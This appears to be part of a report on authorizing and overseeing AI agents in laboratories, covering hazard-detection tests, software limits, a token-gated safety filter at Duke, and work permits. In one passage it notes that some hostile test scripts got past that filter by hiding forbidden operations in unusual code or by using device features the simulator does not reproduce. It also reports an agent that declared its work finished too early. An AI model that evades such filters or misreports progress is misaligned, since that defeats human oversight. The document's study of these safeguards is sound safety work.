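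The most useful measure of whether a model can find hazards that an analysis missed is the share of known hazards it finds without prompting. GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators had listed, while people found about 85%. The model did worse at naming the ways those factors could cause harm, finding 61% of them, and only 26% of the ones it named were on the annotators' list. At those rates, if a batch of procedures contained ten real hazards, the model would find about six and also give about 17 warnings that matched nothing on the list.

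Some of those 17 warnings could be right. The test scores models against the annotators' list, so a model loses marks for reporting a hazard the annotators overlooked. The test therefore can't measure whether models find hazards that people miss. GPT-5.2 also generated many of the candidate tasks from examples by human experts, so the test may lack situations that a language model is unlikely to generate.

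### Turning instructions into robot steps

An agent that recognizes every hazard can still write a dangerous procedure if it gets an amount wrong or leaves out a step. The best evidence on such errors comes from AutoLabs, an agent at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). AutoLabs writes instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals. Without the agent, a scientist and an engineer can take weeks to work out the steps together, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

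*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 configurations of the agent on five experiments and ran each configuration ten times. The configurations differed in their language models, in whether one agent or several did the work, and in whether the agents had calculation tools and checked their own output. The researchers had written the correct steps for each experiment by hand.

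In the best configuration, the root-mean-square error in chemical amounts was about 3% of the range of correct amounts. An average this low can still hide a dangerous mistake. The error would also be 3% if 99 out of 100 amounts were exactly right and the last was wrong by 30% of the range.

In one experiment, models without step-by-step reasoning treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as if it were pure, so a 500-microlitre sample that needed 500 microlitres of the solution would get 5. Too little ethylene carbonate only spoils the experiment, but an agent that treated a pure acid as a 1% solution would add a hundred times too much. Reasoning models mostly interpreted the instruction correctly, and their error in this experiment was more than 80% lower.

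Models also left out steps that the description only implied. The journal version of *AutoLabs*, published in June 2026, reports that they omitted a required cooling step about half the time, but almost never when the description gave the target temperature.

Human review did not reliably correct the agent's mistakes. A systems engineer with deep knowledge of the robot corrected many calculation errors but missed absent stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. A cap mattered at Oak Ridge, though it may seem minor next to the chemistry. Three data scientists and software engineers who also tried AutoLabs answered its questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the results were worse than when the agent used its own judgement.

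PNNL writes that AutoLabs successfully translated the descriptions in every instance. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports more modest results. The robot's software could always load the instructions for four of the five experiments but had occasional trouble with the fifth, and the robot fully carried out two. Instructions that load without errors can still specify the wrong amount of acid.

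AutoLabs used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that a newer agent wrote a successful protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time in three simulated laboratories. This is good evidence of progress in translating instructions but weaker evidence about safety, because a simulation includes failures such as a burst vessel only if someone has programmed them.

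### Limits that software can check

A laboratory can avoid relying on the agent's memory and judgement for hazards it already knows about. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, borrows the idea of an operating domain from self-driving cars. A car's domain might be motorways in dry weather. A laboratory's domain is a set of limits on everything software can track, including temperatures, pressures, positions, materials and progress through the procedure:

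C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here x is the state of the laboratory, and each cᵢ is one limit. If any of them rises above zero, the laboratory has left its domain. The acetone cleaning job from the start could have these three:

- c₁ = temperature in °C − 45
- c₂ = volume in millilitres − 200
- c₃ = 1 if the container is closed, and 0 if it is open

The third limit lets software check the condition for dismissing pressure as a hazard. If an agent moved the job into capped vials, c₃ would become 1 and the software would reject the job.

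*Safe-SDL* also describes how to enforce a limit while conditions are changing. Software calculates the remaining margin, which for the acetone is 45 − T at temperature T, and lets it shrink only in proportion to what is left:

maximum heating rate = γ × (45 − T)

If γ is 0.1 per minute, the acetone is allowed to warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 25 °C, and by at most 0.5 °C a minute at 40 °C. If an agent requested 1 °C a minute at 40 °C, the software would reduce the rate to 0.5 °C a minute. The acetone would approach 45 °C more and more slowly without passing it, and the software would change the agent's plan no more than necessary.

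The framework treats each step like a bank transfer, which should either go through completely or not at all. Before the step runs, software reserves the equipment, records its state, simulates the step and tests the simulated result against the limits. Afterwards, it confirms that the equipment is in the expected state.

The mathematics guarantees only that the laboratory stays within its written limits, and only if the controls can affect the outcome. The Los Alamos drum had no heater to turn down, so it needed a limit on which materials could go in together. *Safe-SDL* allows for limits on chemical compatibility, but writing one takes more than setting a threshold for a sensor reading.

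Many existing checks do not assess the chemistry. At the University of Toronto, an agent chose which of 28 small reactions to measure next, within limits that a researcher had approved. During the agent's 465 tool calls, software refused or deferred 12 requests, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample that was already waiting. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks could stop the agent from using the instrument at the wrong time, but not from proposing a hazardous reaction.

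Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent that an overlapping group of researchers described in June 2026. It would assess the hazards before a person approved the limits for a series of experiments. This order makes sense because the agent's conclusions could then become limits, such as a maximum amount or a ban on closed vials, that simple software could enforce throughout the series. If the agent instead assessed commands one at a time, it could easily miss a dangerous combination, because a command such as "Add 2 kilograms of absorbent" is reasonable for most drums.

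### What a chemical check needs to know

The 2024 review *Risks of AI Scientists* describes an early safeguard in the chemistry agent ChemCrow, which screened users' requests to keep malicious users from making hazardous chemicals with it. That screening would not have helped at Los Alamos, where nobody wanted to make anything dangerous. To decide whether two materials may go into the same drum, software needs their exact composition. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an agent that looks up safety information by CAS number, a registry number that identifies a chemical substance. In one demonstration, the agent worked out the product of phenol and chlorine, and its safety module warned that the product was toxic. A registry number works well for a pure substance, but cat litter is a mixture with a brand name, so someone first has to identify its ingredients.

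The check also needs quantities. In the Toronto experiment, 24 of the 28 reactions combined an organic compound with an oxidizer, the same general pairing as in the Los Alamos drum. A rule banning that pairing would have blocked nearly the whole experiment. But each reaction was 0.2 millilitres, and even the well with the most potassium permanganate, the best-performing oxidizer, held only about 1.3 milligrams of it. A waste drum can hold tens of millions of times as much oxidizer.

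Compatibility data usually come as a chart that sorts substances into classes, such as acids, oxidizers and fuels, and marks which pairs are dangerous. A mixture of n ingredients has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a drum with six ingredients requires 15 lookups. Software can do these instantly and will not skip one, as a tired reviewer might. But a chart of pairs can miss a reaction that needs three ingredients or a particular temperature, and it covers only pairs that someone has studied.

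Finally, the check needs the true state of the apparatus. VERID, a system from Google, keeps a running model of a laboratory robot's equipment, including what each container holds, and tests each block of commands on a copy of the model before anything moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the software rejected the move, and the agent used seven tips instead.

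A running model can still diverge from reality. In another of VERID's tests, an agent had to halve the concentration of four dyes eleven times in a row. Dye settled at the bottom of the wells and some of the tips pressed against the well bottoms, so for three of the dyes each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, the last well would be about 34 times as concentrated as planned. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing, but a person had to watch the video to find both causes.

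With dye and water, the result is a wasted plate. If the liquid were an oxidizer, a compatibility check that used the planned concentration could approve a mixture that was actually 34 times stronger. VERID also includes chemical compatibility rules, but its published tests used only dyes and water, so they provide no evidence of how well those rules work.

### "Organic kitty litter" in nitrate waste

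In a hypothetical version of the Los Alamos accident, an agent directs a robot that repacks nitrate waste. The approved absorbent, zeolite, has run out, but the stockroom has a product labelled "organic kitty litter". The agent proposes using it, correctly noting that some kitty litters contain zeolite and that this one absorbs plenty of liquid.

The outcome depends on what the software compares, and on whether the product's composition is in the database.

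| Check | What it compares | Composition recorded as wheat | Composition missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | "Kitty litter" with a list of approved absorbents | Pass | Pass |
| Function | Liquid absorbed with the amount required | Pass | Pass |
| Chemical class | Each ingredient with everything else in the drum | Fail | Must refuse |

The name and function checks give correct results, because the product is kitty litter and the drum would contain no free liquid. Neither check tests whether the litter can react with the waste.

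The chemical class check takes more steps. Software replaces the product with its ingredients, mainly starch and other plant material, and classes them as fuel and the sodium nitrate in the waste as an oxidizer. The chart marks fuel and oxidizer as incompatible, so the software then checks the quantities. In the idealized reaction for the Los Alamos drum, 1 kilogram of sodium nitrate can consume about 440 grams of carbohydrate. A mixture with equal weights of the two has more than enough fuel to react with all the nitrate, so the check rejects the proposal, though it would accept zeolite.

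The first step is impossible without the composition. A badly designed check would search the chart for "organic kitty litter", find no entry and report no conflicts. The software therefore needs a third result, "unknown", and must treat it as a refusal until someone supplies the composition.

The agent might wrongly guess that an unfamiliar brand of litter is clay, because most cat litter is. The supplier's safety data sheet might not correct the error. US rules require these sheets to disclose hazardous ingredients, but the wheat in this litter is not hazardous on its own, so the sheet could truthfully list none. An agent that took this to mean the litter was safe to mix with nitrates would repeat the original mistake. A chemist could ask the supplier what the litter is made from, or test a small sample to see whether it burns.

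Checking only the new ingredient would also miss hazards from the existing ones. Even if the agent went back to zeolite, a drum like the one at Los Alamos would still contain the organic neutralizer triethanolamine. The software has to compare everything that will be in the drum, including ingredients that someone approved years ago.

Refusing whenever data are missing will block some harmless work. This is acceptable for packing waste, because a site uses only a few absorbents and needs to record the composition of each only once. A research laboratory with thousands of bottles would get many more refusals, and people might start entering guesses to get past them. It could apply the strict rule only to large quantities and strong oxidizers, and otherwise rely on small volumes to limit the harm from a mistake. The section on work authorization covers who may approve an exception.

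Software could also have caught the original error at Los Alamos by comparing documents, without any knowledge of chemistry. A language model given both the specialists' recommendation and the procedure would very likely have noticed that the absorbent and its ratio had changed, but someone would have had to link the two documents first. A comparison only finds differences, and some differences are improvements, so a chemist would still have had to decide whether the change was safe.

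### Hazards that come from the agent

The checks so far concern the chemicals and equipment. The agent is also part of the experiment, and a laboratory should analyse how the agent could fail, as it would for a heater. That analysis should cover at least five kinds of failure.

An agent may make wrong assumptions to fill gaps in its instructions. In the VERID dilution test, the agent used the default position for the pipette tips, at the very bottom of the well, which caused much of the trouble. A procedure could list the values that the agent assumed separately from those that came from a person, a measurement or a data sheet. A reviewer short of time could then check the assumptions first, and software could reject assumed values for a short list of quantities, such as the concentration of an acid.

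**Misread units** are a familiar problem in human work too, and AutoLabs sometimes used different units from the correct procedure. The most extreme errors are often the easiest to stop. If an agent specifies 500 millilitres instead of 500 microlitres, the liquid will not fit in a 2-millilitre vial. Smaller errors are harder to catch. Concentrated sulfuric acid weighs about 1.83 grams per millilitre, so an agent that read "100 milligrams" as "100 microlitres" would add 83% too much, and the extra acid would still fit in the vial. Software can reject any number without a unit and do the conversions itself, using densities from a reference table.

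AutoLabs had tools for calculating volumes, but in the version that Panapitiya and colleagues described in 2025, they got the density and molecular weight from a language model. The arithmetic was reliable, but its inputs could be wrong in the same way as the agent's own numbers. Rock-Torcivia lists a curated chemical database among the safeguards in the 2026 version, which would be an improvement for any value that comes from it.

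**Substitutes that look equivalent** can be names as well as materials like cat litter. One of the AutoLabs tools needed the name "28% ammonia" to calculate a concentration, but the agent gave it "ammonia". A person in a hurry can take both names to mean the same bottle. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving each bottle a code for one composition, strength and grade, and letting the agent order materials only by code. This would prevent errors from shortened names, though the agent could still pick the wrong code.

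Rare accidents happen more often when robots repeat a procedure faster. According to PNNL, robots such as Big Kahuna let researchers perform 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand. If each run of a procedure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting a vial, a lab that does five runs a day will burst a vial about every 200 days. At 50 runs a day, this will happen about every 20 days, even though the risk per run is the same.

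The hazard analysis should limit the total amount of an explosive compound in a hood as well as the amount in each vial. If a group allows 100 milligrams per vial and a robot prepares 50 vials in one hood, the hood contains 5 grams.

Speed also makes it easy to repeat a command by accident. If a network fault hides the confirmation that a robot has added 5 millilitres of acid, the agent may send the command again, and the vial gets 10. In the Toronto experiment, software refused three identical repeated requests to prevent a runaway loop. Each command that adds material could have a unique number, so that the robot executes it only once even if it arrives several times. People may not be watching when a command is repeated. The Toronto agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples in that time.

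Many agents can share one error if they run on the same model. In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of approving a particular dangerous substitution. If people at each site decide independently, there is about a 10% chance per year that at least one site gets it wrong, and practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten rely on one model that makes the same decision at every site, there is a 1% chance per year that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases.

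An error shared across sites is worse because DOE's feedback system depends on one site learning from another's accident. Los Alamos put wheat litter into drums for more than a year before one burst. If ten sites had done the same, there would have been ten times as many drums to find. But a laboratory can correct a shared error everywhere at once by changing one rule or one model, if it knows which sites used that model and what they made with it. That requires every site to record the model and its version with each procedure.

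### When one model reviews another's procedure

A second model could review every procedure that an agent writes. It may know more chemistry than any one human reviewer, it can read all the background documents, and it doesn't lose concentration at the end of a shift. Most current models would probably recognize the danger in the Los Alamos drum if someone asked them directly whether starch is safe to mix with nitrate salts.

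The Toronto experiment also shows that a recent model can notice problems in data that nobody told it to look for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, saw from the carbon isotope proportions that an impurity was mixed in with the weakest results, so it reported them as upper bounds. It also flagged two samples that had probably failed to reach the instrument. Noticing a hazard is a different task, but it also requires attention to something that doesn't fit.

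In tests, AI agents have generally written more accurate protocols with some kind of review. *PRISM* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that included a critic and a validator, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to plan a common genetic test. The team's protocols were more often correct. In AutoLabs, an open-ended self-check cut the error in chemical amounts by more than half in most configurations. The self-check also added unnecessary water steps, and part of the benefit probably came from using a reasoning model as the checker.

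The main objection is that the author and the reviewer may miss the same hazards. Suppose each misses one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one hazard in a hundred gets past both. But if the reviewer misses six of every ten hazards that the author missed, six in a hundred get past both. Two copies of one model with the same instructions could easily overlap that much in what they miss.

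Using models from different companies to write and review a procedure should help catch errors. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) tested seven models as authors and three as reviewers on 30 protocols, and ran its robot demonstrations with GPT-5 as the author and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. But different companies train their models on much of the same published science, so an unpublished near miss, such as the one in 2007 at Texas Tech, is likely to be missing from every model's training data. A high pass rate doesn't rule out such shared gaps, because an error that both models overlook counts as a pass.

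Human reviewers have shared blind spots too. The many people who signed off on the SLAC switchgear job had all worked from the same misleading documents. So the useful comparison is between a particular pair of reviewers, to see how much their mistakes overlap. A laboratory could measure this by planting known hazards in real procedures, such as a missing cap or a tenfold error in concentration, and counting how many the second reviewer catches among those the first missed. No one appears to have done this for hazard analyses written by agents.

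Planted hazards are limited to those someone has thought of, so recent accidents would make a better test. A laboratory could give a model the work documents from before an accident and see whether it identifies the hazard. The Los Alamos drum is too well known for this, because models have almost certainly read about it. DOE published its findings on the Oak Ridge vial only in November 2026, so a model trained before then would have had to recognize the danger of the sealed vial without having read them.

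On present evidence, a model is worth using as an extra reviewer, because a false warning wastes a few minutes while a missed hazard can do much more harm. It should not replace the chemical class check or a person who knows the equipment. It is also worth using only if it produces few enough warnings for reviewers to read. At GPT-5.2's rate in *LABSHIELD*, nearly three out of four warnings would match no known hazard, and reviewers would soon start skimming them.

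How the laboratory sets up the review may matter as much as which model it chooses. A reviewer that sees only the author's summary, "approved absorbent added", has nothing to object to. It should get the purchase record, the composition and a list of what is already in the drum, and write down the hazards it sees before reading the author's analysis. Even then, if someone had entered the wheat litter in the database as zeolite, every model and the chemical class check would approve it, and someone would have to open the bag to find the error.

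## Work authorization for an AI agent

Work needs separate permission to start after the hazard analysis is finished. Under SLAC's *Work Planning and Control Procedure* (2025), people plan the work, authorize it and then release it. Release is the final go-ahead, given at the place and time of the job. It usually comes from the supervisor in a worker's own area, and from the building or area manager elsewhere (SLAC, 2025).

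An agent with a working password for an instrument can skip all of these stages. In 2026, two university groups each formally limited an agent's access to its equipment. The Duke University group uses software to check every request, while at the University of Toronto a researcher approves a whole series of measurements in advance.

### One token per request

The Duke group works with trapped ions, charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool them and control their quantum states. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that writes the control programs from scratch. The agent cannot send them directly to the equipment. Every request goes to a separate program, the safety filter, which passes it on only if it has a token, a digital permission that matches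 the exact contents of that request. If the agent changes a single number, it needs a new token.

For a script that the agent has written, the filter makes two checks:

1. It scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would reach the host computer's operating system.
2. It runs the script on a simulator, where software models stand in for the real devices, and lists every operation the script would perform. It then compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device.

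The filter blocks a script if any value is over its limit. If a script uses a device with no limits on file, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person. No language model takes part in the decision, so the agent cannot change it with a persuasive explanation.

People issue the tokens for sensitive actions, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, because all the ions would then be lost. These tokens can cover a set number of uses, and the operator can revoke them. The agent cannot operate the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, because the filter rejects any script that uses it. The agent also cannot operate the oven that supplies the atoms, because the oven is not connected to it.

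This arrangement separates the agent's capability, which is the range of programs it can write, from its authority, which is what the filter lets through. A better model would write better programs, but the filter would still limit it to the same voltages. A simple script with unrestricted access to the oven could do more damage than a far more capable agent with no access.

The agent built a five-stage calibration that cools the ions and measures how well the lasers control them. The operator started each stage with a one-line prompt and some hardware details. Only the third stage needed further advice. The operator told the agent to take more measurements and asked for a faster cooling sequence, and the agent shortened the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

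The next task was harder. Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ion. The agent measured this field and programmed a waveform generator to cancel it. The ion's signal first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds without the cancelling field, and lasted about 1.5 milliseconds with it.

The operator had to step in repeatedly to get this result. The agent kept adjusting the overall strength and timing of its waveform after this had stopped helping, and several times it declared the work finished too early. The solution was to correct each frequency in the waveform separately. When the researchers later asked the same model the underlying physics questions in a new conversation, it answered correctly.

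### What the token does not cover

Wang and colleagues also tested their own filter with 1,932 scripts, 631 of which were ordinary calibration scripts. The filter approved all 631 and blocked every script that openly commanded a value beyond a limit. Some hostile scripts got through by hiding a forbidden operation in unusual code or by using device features that the simulator does not reproduce. The group also left open a separate route that lets other software run the agent's files before review.

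The group designed the filter for an agent that makes honest mistakes. For such mistakes, the choice of limits matters more than whether an agent could get around them. Several lasers could each stay within their own limit but together deliver too much power to one spot, unless the operator had also set a limit on their combined power.

The simulator also cannot predict what a real measurement will show. Its light detector always reports zero, so a script that raised a laser's power only after detecting light would look harmless in simulation. The filter rejects such scripts when it identifies them. Simulating every possible outcome would be impractical, because a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has about a million paths (2²⁰).

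Calibrations don't need such scripts because their steps are fixed in advance. Chemistry often does, because nobody knows beforehand how long an ordinary instruction like "heat until the solid dissolves" will take. A simulated run would be weak evidence for a procedure like that, so the limits have to act during the run, as a cap on the heating rate does.

### One approval for a whole campaign

The Toronto agent did not need a new permission for each of the 28 small reactions it measured. Liu and colleagues had an expert state the requirements, and the agent turned them into proposed limits. These covered the objective, the scoring method, the instrument settings, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could sample. The researcher approved the limits once and used a separate switch to let the agent act. The approval and the switch resemble SLAC's authorization and release,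 except that one person controlled both. When the agent tried to make an injection before the switch was on, software blocked it, and the agent posted a request for the researcher.

The instrument combined liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Within the limits, the agent chose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat. It got usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate made far more of the desired dye than any other oxidant. A separate analysis with the manufacturer's software also found that permanganate made the most dye, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye.

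The researcher had asked for every well, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could choose wells effectively with few injections. Liu and colleagues tested that in 23 simulated campaigns that replayed the recorded data. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent always identified the best well, typically measuring it around the seventh injection. Choosing at random would take 14.5 injections on average. But in the one campaign with enough injections for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection. If that result holds up, a limit changes how an agent chooses experiments as well as how many it can run.

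The campaign provides less evidence about safety. The software checked operations but not chemistry, which was enough because people had reviewed the reactions and mixed them by hand. The agent was authorized to draw samples of a fraction of a microlitre from finished reactions. If it had also mixed the reactions, a limit on the number of injections would not have protected anyone from a dangerous combination of chemicals.

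### What a permit should contain

DOE laboratories already write down much of what an agent's work permit would need to include. SLAC's planning form for complex work includes the location, the start and end dates, the planner, the planner's line manager, the authorized people and the scope. For work with hazards such as toxic gas, Berkeley Lab has experts review the controls, materials and equipment before line management approves the work.

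The permit below adds what a supervisor can take for granted with a person. It is a proposal with no known tests. In this invented example, an agent directs a robot that cleans steel parts in warm acetone.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Clean 200 steel parts and weigh each one afterwards |
| Materials | Acetone, stockroom code A-114, and the parts from batch 7; nothing else |
| Ranges | 20 to 45 °C; at most 200 millilitres in a bath |
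| Totals | At most 1 litre of acetone in the hood; 10 baths in all |
| Equipment | Robot 2, hood 4, open beakers, and the heater that cannot exceed 45 °C |
| Duration | Monday to Friday, 08:00 to 18:00, for one week |
| Agent | Versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the control software |
| Accountable person | The group leader, by name, and a named deputy |
| Void if | The hood alarm sounds, a temperature reading is missing, or anyone replaces the heater, the hood or the model |

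The permit lists the acetone by its stockroom code because the word "solvent" would also allow hexane. It specifies beakers because the hazard analysis is valid only for open containers.

A limit blocks one command, whereas a void condition ends permission for all of them. If the agent asks for 50 °C, the software can refuse and the work can go on at 45 °C. If the hood alarm sounds, the agent may not run any command involving warm acetone until someone finds out why the alarm sounded.

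The people who sign the permit and the software that enforces it should use the same document. A signed form and a separate settings file could come to differ, as the specialists' recommendation and the operating procedure did at Los Alamos.

Permits also have to expire in the software. The Duke filter stores its approval of each script so that an identical script can skip the simulation. These approvals have no end date. Suppose a script sets an amplifier to 80% of full power, within a limit of 90%. The amplifier later overheats, and the operator lowers the limit to 60%. The old script can still run at 80% until the operator remembers to delete its approval.

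Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because simulating every script again after each change would take too long. Repeating the simulation may be unnecessary, though, because the simulator's list of operations does not depend on the limits. The filter could store that list with the approval and compare it with the current limits each time. Comparing a few thousand numbers takes far less time than another simulation.

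### Which changes need a person

Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* requires new authorization "whenever work changes significantly". An experienced supervisor can interpret "significantly", but software needs a list of the changes that count. One possible list assigns changes to three authorization routes.

| Route | Changes to the acetone job |
|---|---|
| Passes automatically | Cleaning the parts in a different order, working at 35 °C instead of 30 °C, or repeating a bath within the total |
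| Goes to a person | Running for a second week, cleaning 50 more parts, or using an identical robot in the next hood |
| Reopens the hazard analysis | Using another solvent, closing the container, allowing a larger bath, removing a control, or continuing after a result that nobody expected |

A change belongs on the third route if it contradicts an assumption in the hazard analysis. Screening for unreviewed safety questions works similarly, but at Los Alamos it relied on a reviewer recognizing an absorbent as a fuel. A new stockroom code is much easier to recognize, so any new code should reopen the analysis, even if the material turns out to be harmless.

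Software should also compare each change with the conditions in the original analysis. If an agent raises a quantity by 10% ten times and a reviewer compares each request only with the previous one, no single step looks significant, but the quantity ends up about 2.6 times as large.

A third-party example shows how much these routes would have to cover in advance. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent measured how a dye's signal changed with its concentration. It judged the first curve poor, discarded the plate and ran a new one with the highest concentration cut from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre. Nobody intervened, and the second curve was good. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that this involved three separate permissions: to judge the data, to use up another plate and to change the experiment.

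With harmless dye, all three could pass automatically. If the sample had come from a patient and could not be replaced, discarding it should have required a person's approval, even though the equipment would have been just as safe. Halving a concentration is also usually safe, so a permit might let an agent lower a concentration freely but require approval to raise it.

The approved route also has to be easy to use. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, without going through the approval step. Ten more tiny injections were harmless, and the researcher had the authority to allow them. But if a laboratory routinely edits its records this way, they no longer show who approved what. Liu and colleagues report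 this as a limitation of their system. An "amend" button that repeated the approval step would largely solve it.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, has written rules for agents' changes to its control software. The rules specify which code is sensitive, who owns it, which changes need human approval and what evidence each change must include. QuEra keeps the rules with the code they apply to, where agents and reviewers can find them.

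### Whether a model update is a change

Replacing an agent's model effectively replaces the worker. The new model may be better at the job, but nobody has seen it do this job on this equipment. The old model's qualification should not carry over to it, just as a worker's qualification does not pass to a replacement.

The strongest objection is that models change often and new ones are usually more capable. If laboratories had to reopen every hazard analysis after each update, they would keep using old models, which might make more mistakes.

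Most of the analysis should still hold after a model update, however, because independent limits do not depend on the model. An update affects only the parts of the permit that rely on the agent's judgement, such as expecting it to notice a failed sample transfer. The permit should mark those parts so that, after an update, the laboratory can keep the independent limits, repeat the tests of the agent's judgement and have a person approve the result. Updates take less work when fewer safeguards depend on the agent.

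A model's name is not enough to identify an agent, because some companies can change a model without changing its name. A laboratory should therefore ask for a fixed version or run the model itself. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. The Duke agent worked across many sessions, reloading its goals and progress from text files each time, so its behaviour could change from one day to the next without any update. No manager could approve every line of these files, but a laboratory can save a copy with each day's log. The laboratory should not keep any safety limit only in these files.

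### What could stand in for training

A supervisor who signs SLAC's *SOP Authorization and Release Form* (2025) confirms that the workers are qualified, meaning they have completed their training and have any necessary licences or certificates. The supervisor also confirms that he or she has reviewed the steps, hazards and controls with them. An AI agent can read the procedure in a second, but it has no certificate for the supervisor to check.

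A written examination would be a poor substitute for testing an agent on realistic work. The Duke model answered every physics question correctly when someone asked, but it did not generate those questions itself during the experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long record of earlier attempts, which kept leading the model back to the same approach. Their evidence comes from one campaign, but it suggests testing an agent in long sessions that include work where the first approach stops making progress.

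Tests also need to include physical faults. At Genentech, a biotechnology company, an agent encountered an error caused by bubbles in a protein solution. It tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that the agent should move to a clean well. Anthropic, which developed the agent's model, says the model's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. The agent connected to instruments through the Model Hardware Standard, a specification whose drivers enforce safety limits for each device.

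QuEra used the same standard to qualify a program, which is simpler than an agent. The company's lasers sometimes lose the exact frequency they need, and restoring it used to take an expert 5 to 10 minutes. In QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an agent experimented on a test system and wrote a program to restore the frequency. The company then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each. The program restored the right frequency 695 times out of 700 and did not report success in the other five cases. The program now runs without the agent.

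A fixed program is much easier to qualify than an agent, because its rules don't change and an engineer can read them. If a task repeats often enough, the agent could write a program for it, and the laboratory could test the program thoroughly and authorize only that program. The 700 trials are evidence only about those seven disturbances on that equipment. All five failures were caused by the same condition of the test system, so a laboratory with different equipment would have to run its own trials.

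Work that varies from day to day needs the agent itself. The Toronto replays are a useful model for testing it, because the agent used its real tools and went through the real checks while a simulator returned recorded data. A laboratory could repeat such a test overnight after every model update. The Toronto replays tested whether the agent found the best reaction, so a safety test would need recordings that include faults, such as a blocked line or a drifting sensor.

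An agent could then gain authority in stages, much as a new employee does. It might begin by only reading data, then propose actions for a person to carry out, and later act alone with water and dye before handling anything hazardous. Each stage should qualify it for one kind of task on one set of equipment, because success with dye is weak evidence of how it would respond to a reaction that starts to foam.

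### Why a named manager stays accountable

Passing these tests would make an agent qualified but not accountable for safety. Under ISM, line managers are accountable because they control the conditions that lead to accidents: staffing, maintenance, schedules and money. An agent that runs an experiment controls none of these, so it cannot, for example, hire a second electrician or postpone a job until the laboratory has updated a drawing.

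Penalties work only on people and organizations. DOE could withhold part of Stanford's fee after the shock at SLAC, which gave Stanford a reason to correct the causes. There is nothing comparable to withhold from a model. Its developer can reasonably be held responsible for defects in the model, but not for the condition of each laboratory's equipment.

Work authorization requires more than logging the user's name. The Toronto system attributes the agent's actions to the person who owns the project's online workspace, which makes them easier to trace later. At many laboratories, that person could be a student with no power to refuse the work or repair the instrument. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends naming several people before an unattended run begins, including those who approve the procedure, revoke access, review departures from the plan and investigate a disputed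 result.

A named manager who signs for thousands of an agent's actions could easily become a scapegoat when one goes wrong. Asking for the signature is fair only if the manager can understand what it covers. Nobody can predict every command an agent will send, but a manager can ask what the worst command within the limits would do. For the acetone job, it might spill a litre of flammable liquid on the floor of a ventilated hood with nobody nearby. If no one can answer that question, the limits are too wide for the manager to approve.

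Asking the same question helps when it is unclear who is responsible for a limit. At Duke, the operator who writes the limits is responsible for them, including any limit on the combined power of several lasers. A permit should name whoever writes the limits if that person is not the manager.

### Five hours of approvals a day

The main practical objection to work authorization is the time it takes. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and a person spends one minute on each, review takes five hours, enough to cancel much of the benefit of having the agent. If software sends only 5% of the requests to a person, that person reviews 15 requests in 15 minutes.

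A related objection, which also applies to confirmation prompts at beamlines, is that people who approve hundreds of harmless requests will stop reading them, and approving a request without reading it adds no safety. This is plausible, but no one appears to have measured how quickly it happens in laboratories.

Filtering requests before review can make dangerous ones a larger share of what the reviewer sees and leave more time for each request. Suppose that 3 of the 300 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all of them finds a problem in one of every hundred. If the filter selects 15 requests, including all 3 dangerous ones, the reviewer finds a problem in one of every five and has good reason to read carefully. Spending ten minutes on each of the 15 takes two and a half hours, half the time needed to spend one minute on each of the 300.

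The number of dangerous requests a person sees then depends on which 15 the filter picks. If it chose at random, a person would see about one a week, and about 20 others would go through unseen. Even a filter that caught nine out of ten would let through about two a week. The independent limits on the equipment therefore have to stay in place, however well the filter works.

#### What the filter must get right

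The filter should sort requests by what would happen if the agent were wrong. SLAC already identifies high-consequence work in a similar way, by asking whether the job involves a vital item that nobody could repair or replace, whether an error could release a significant amount of hazardous material, and whether someone could be seriously hurt if the normal controls were insufficient. None of these questions depends on how likely an error is, so a "yes" to any of them could send an agent's request to a person, however well the agent had performed before.

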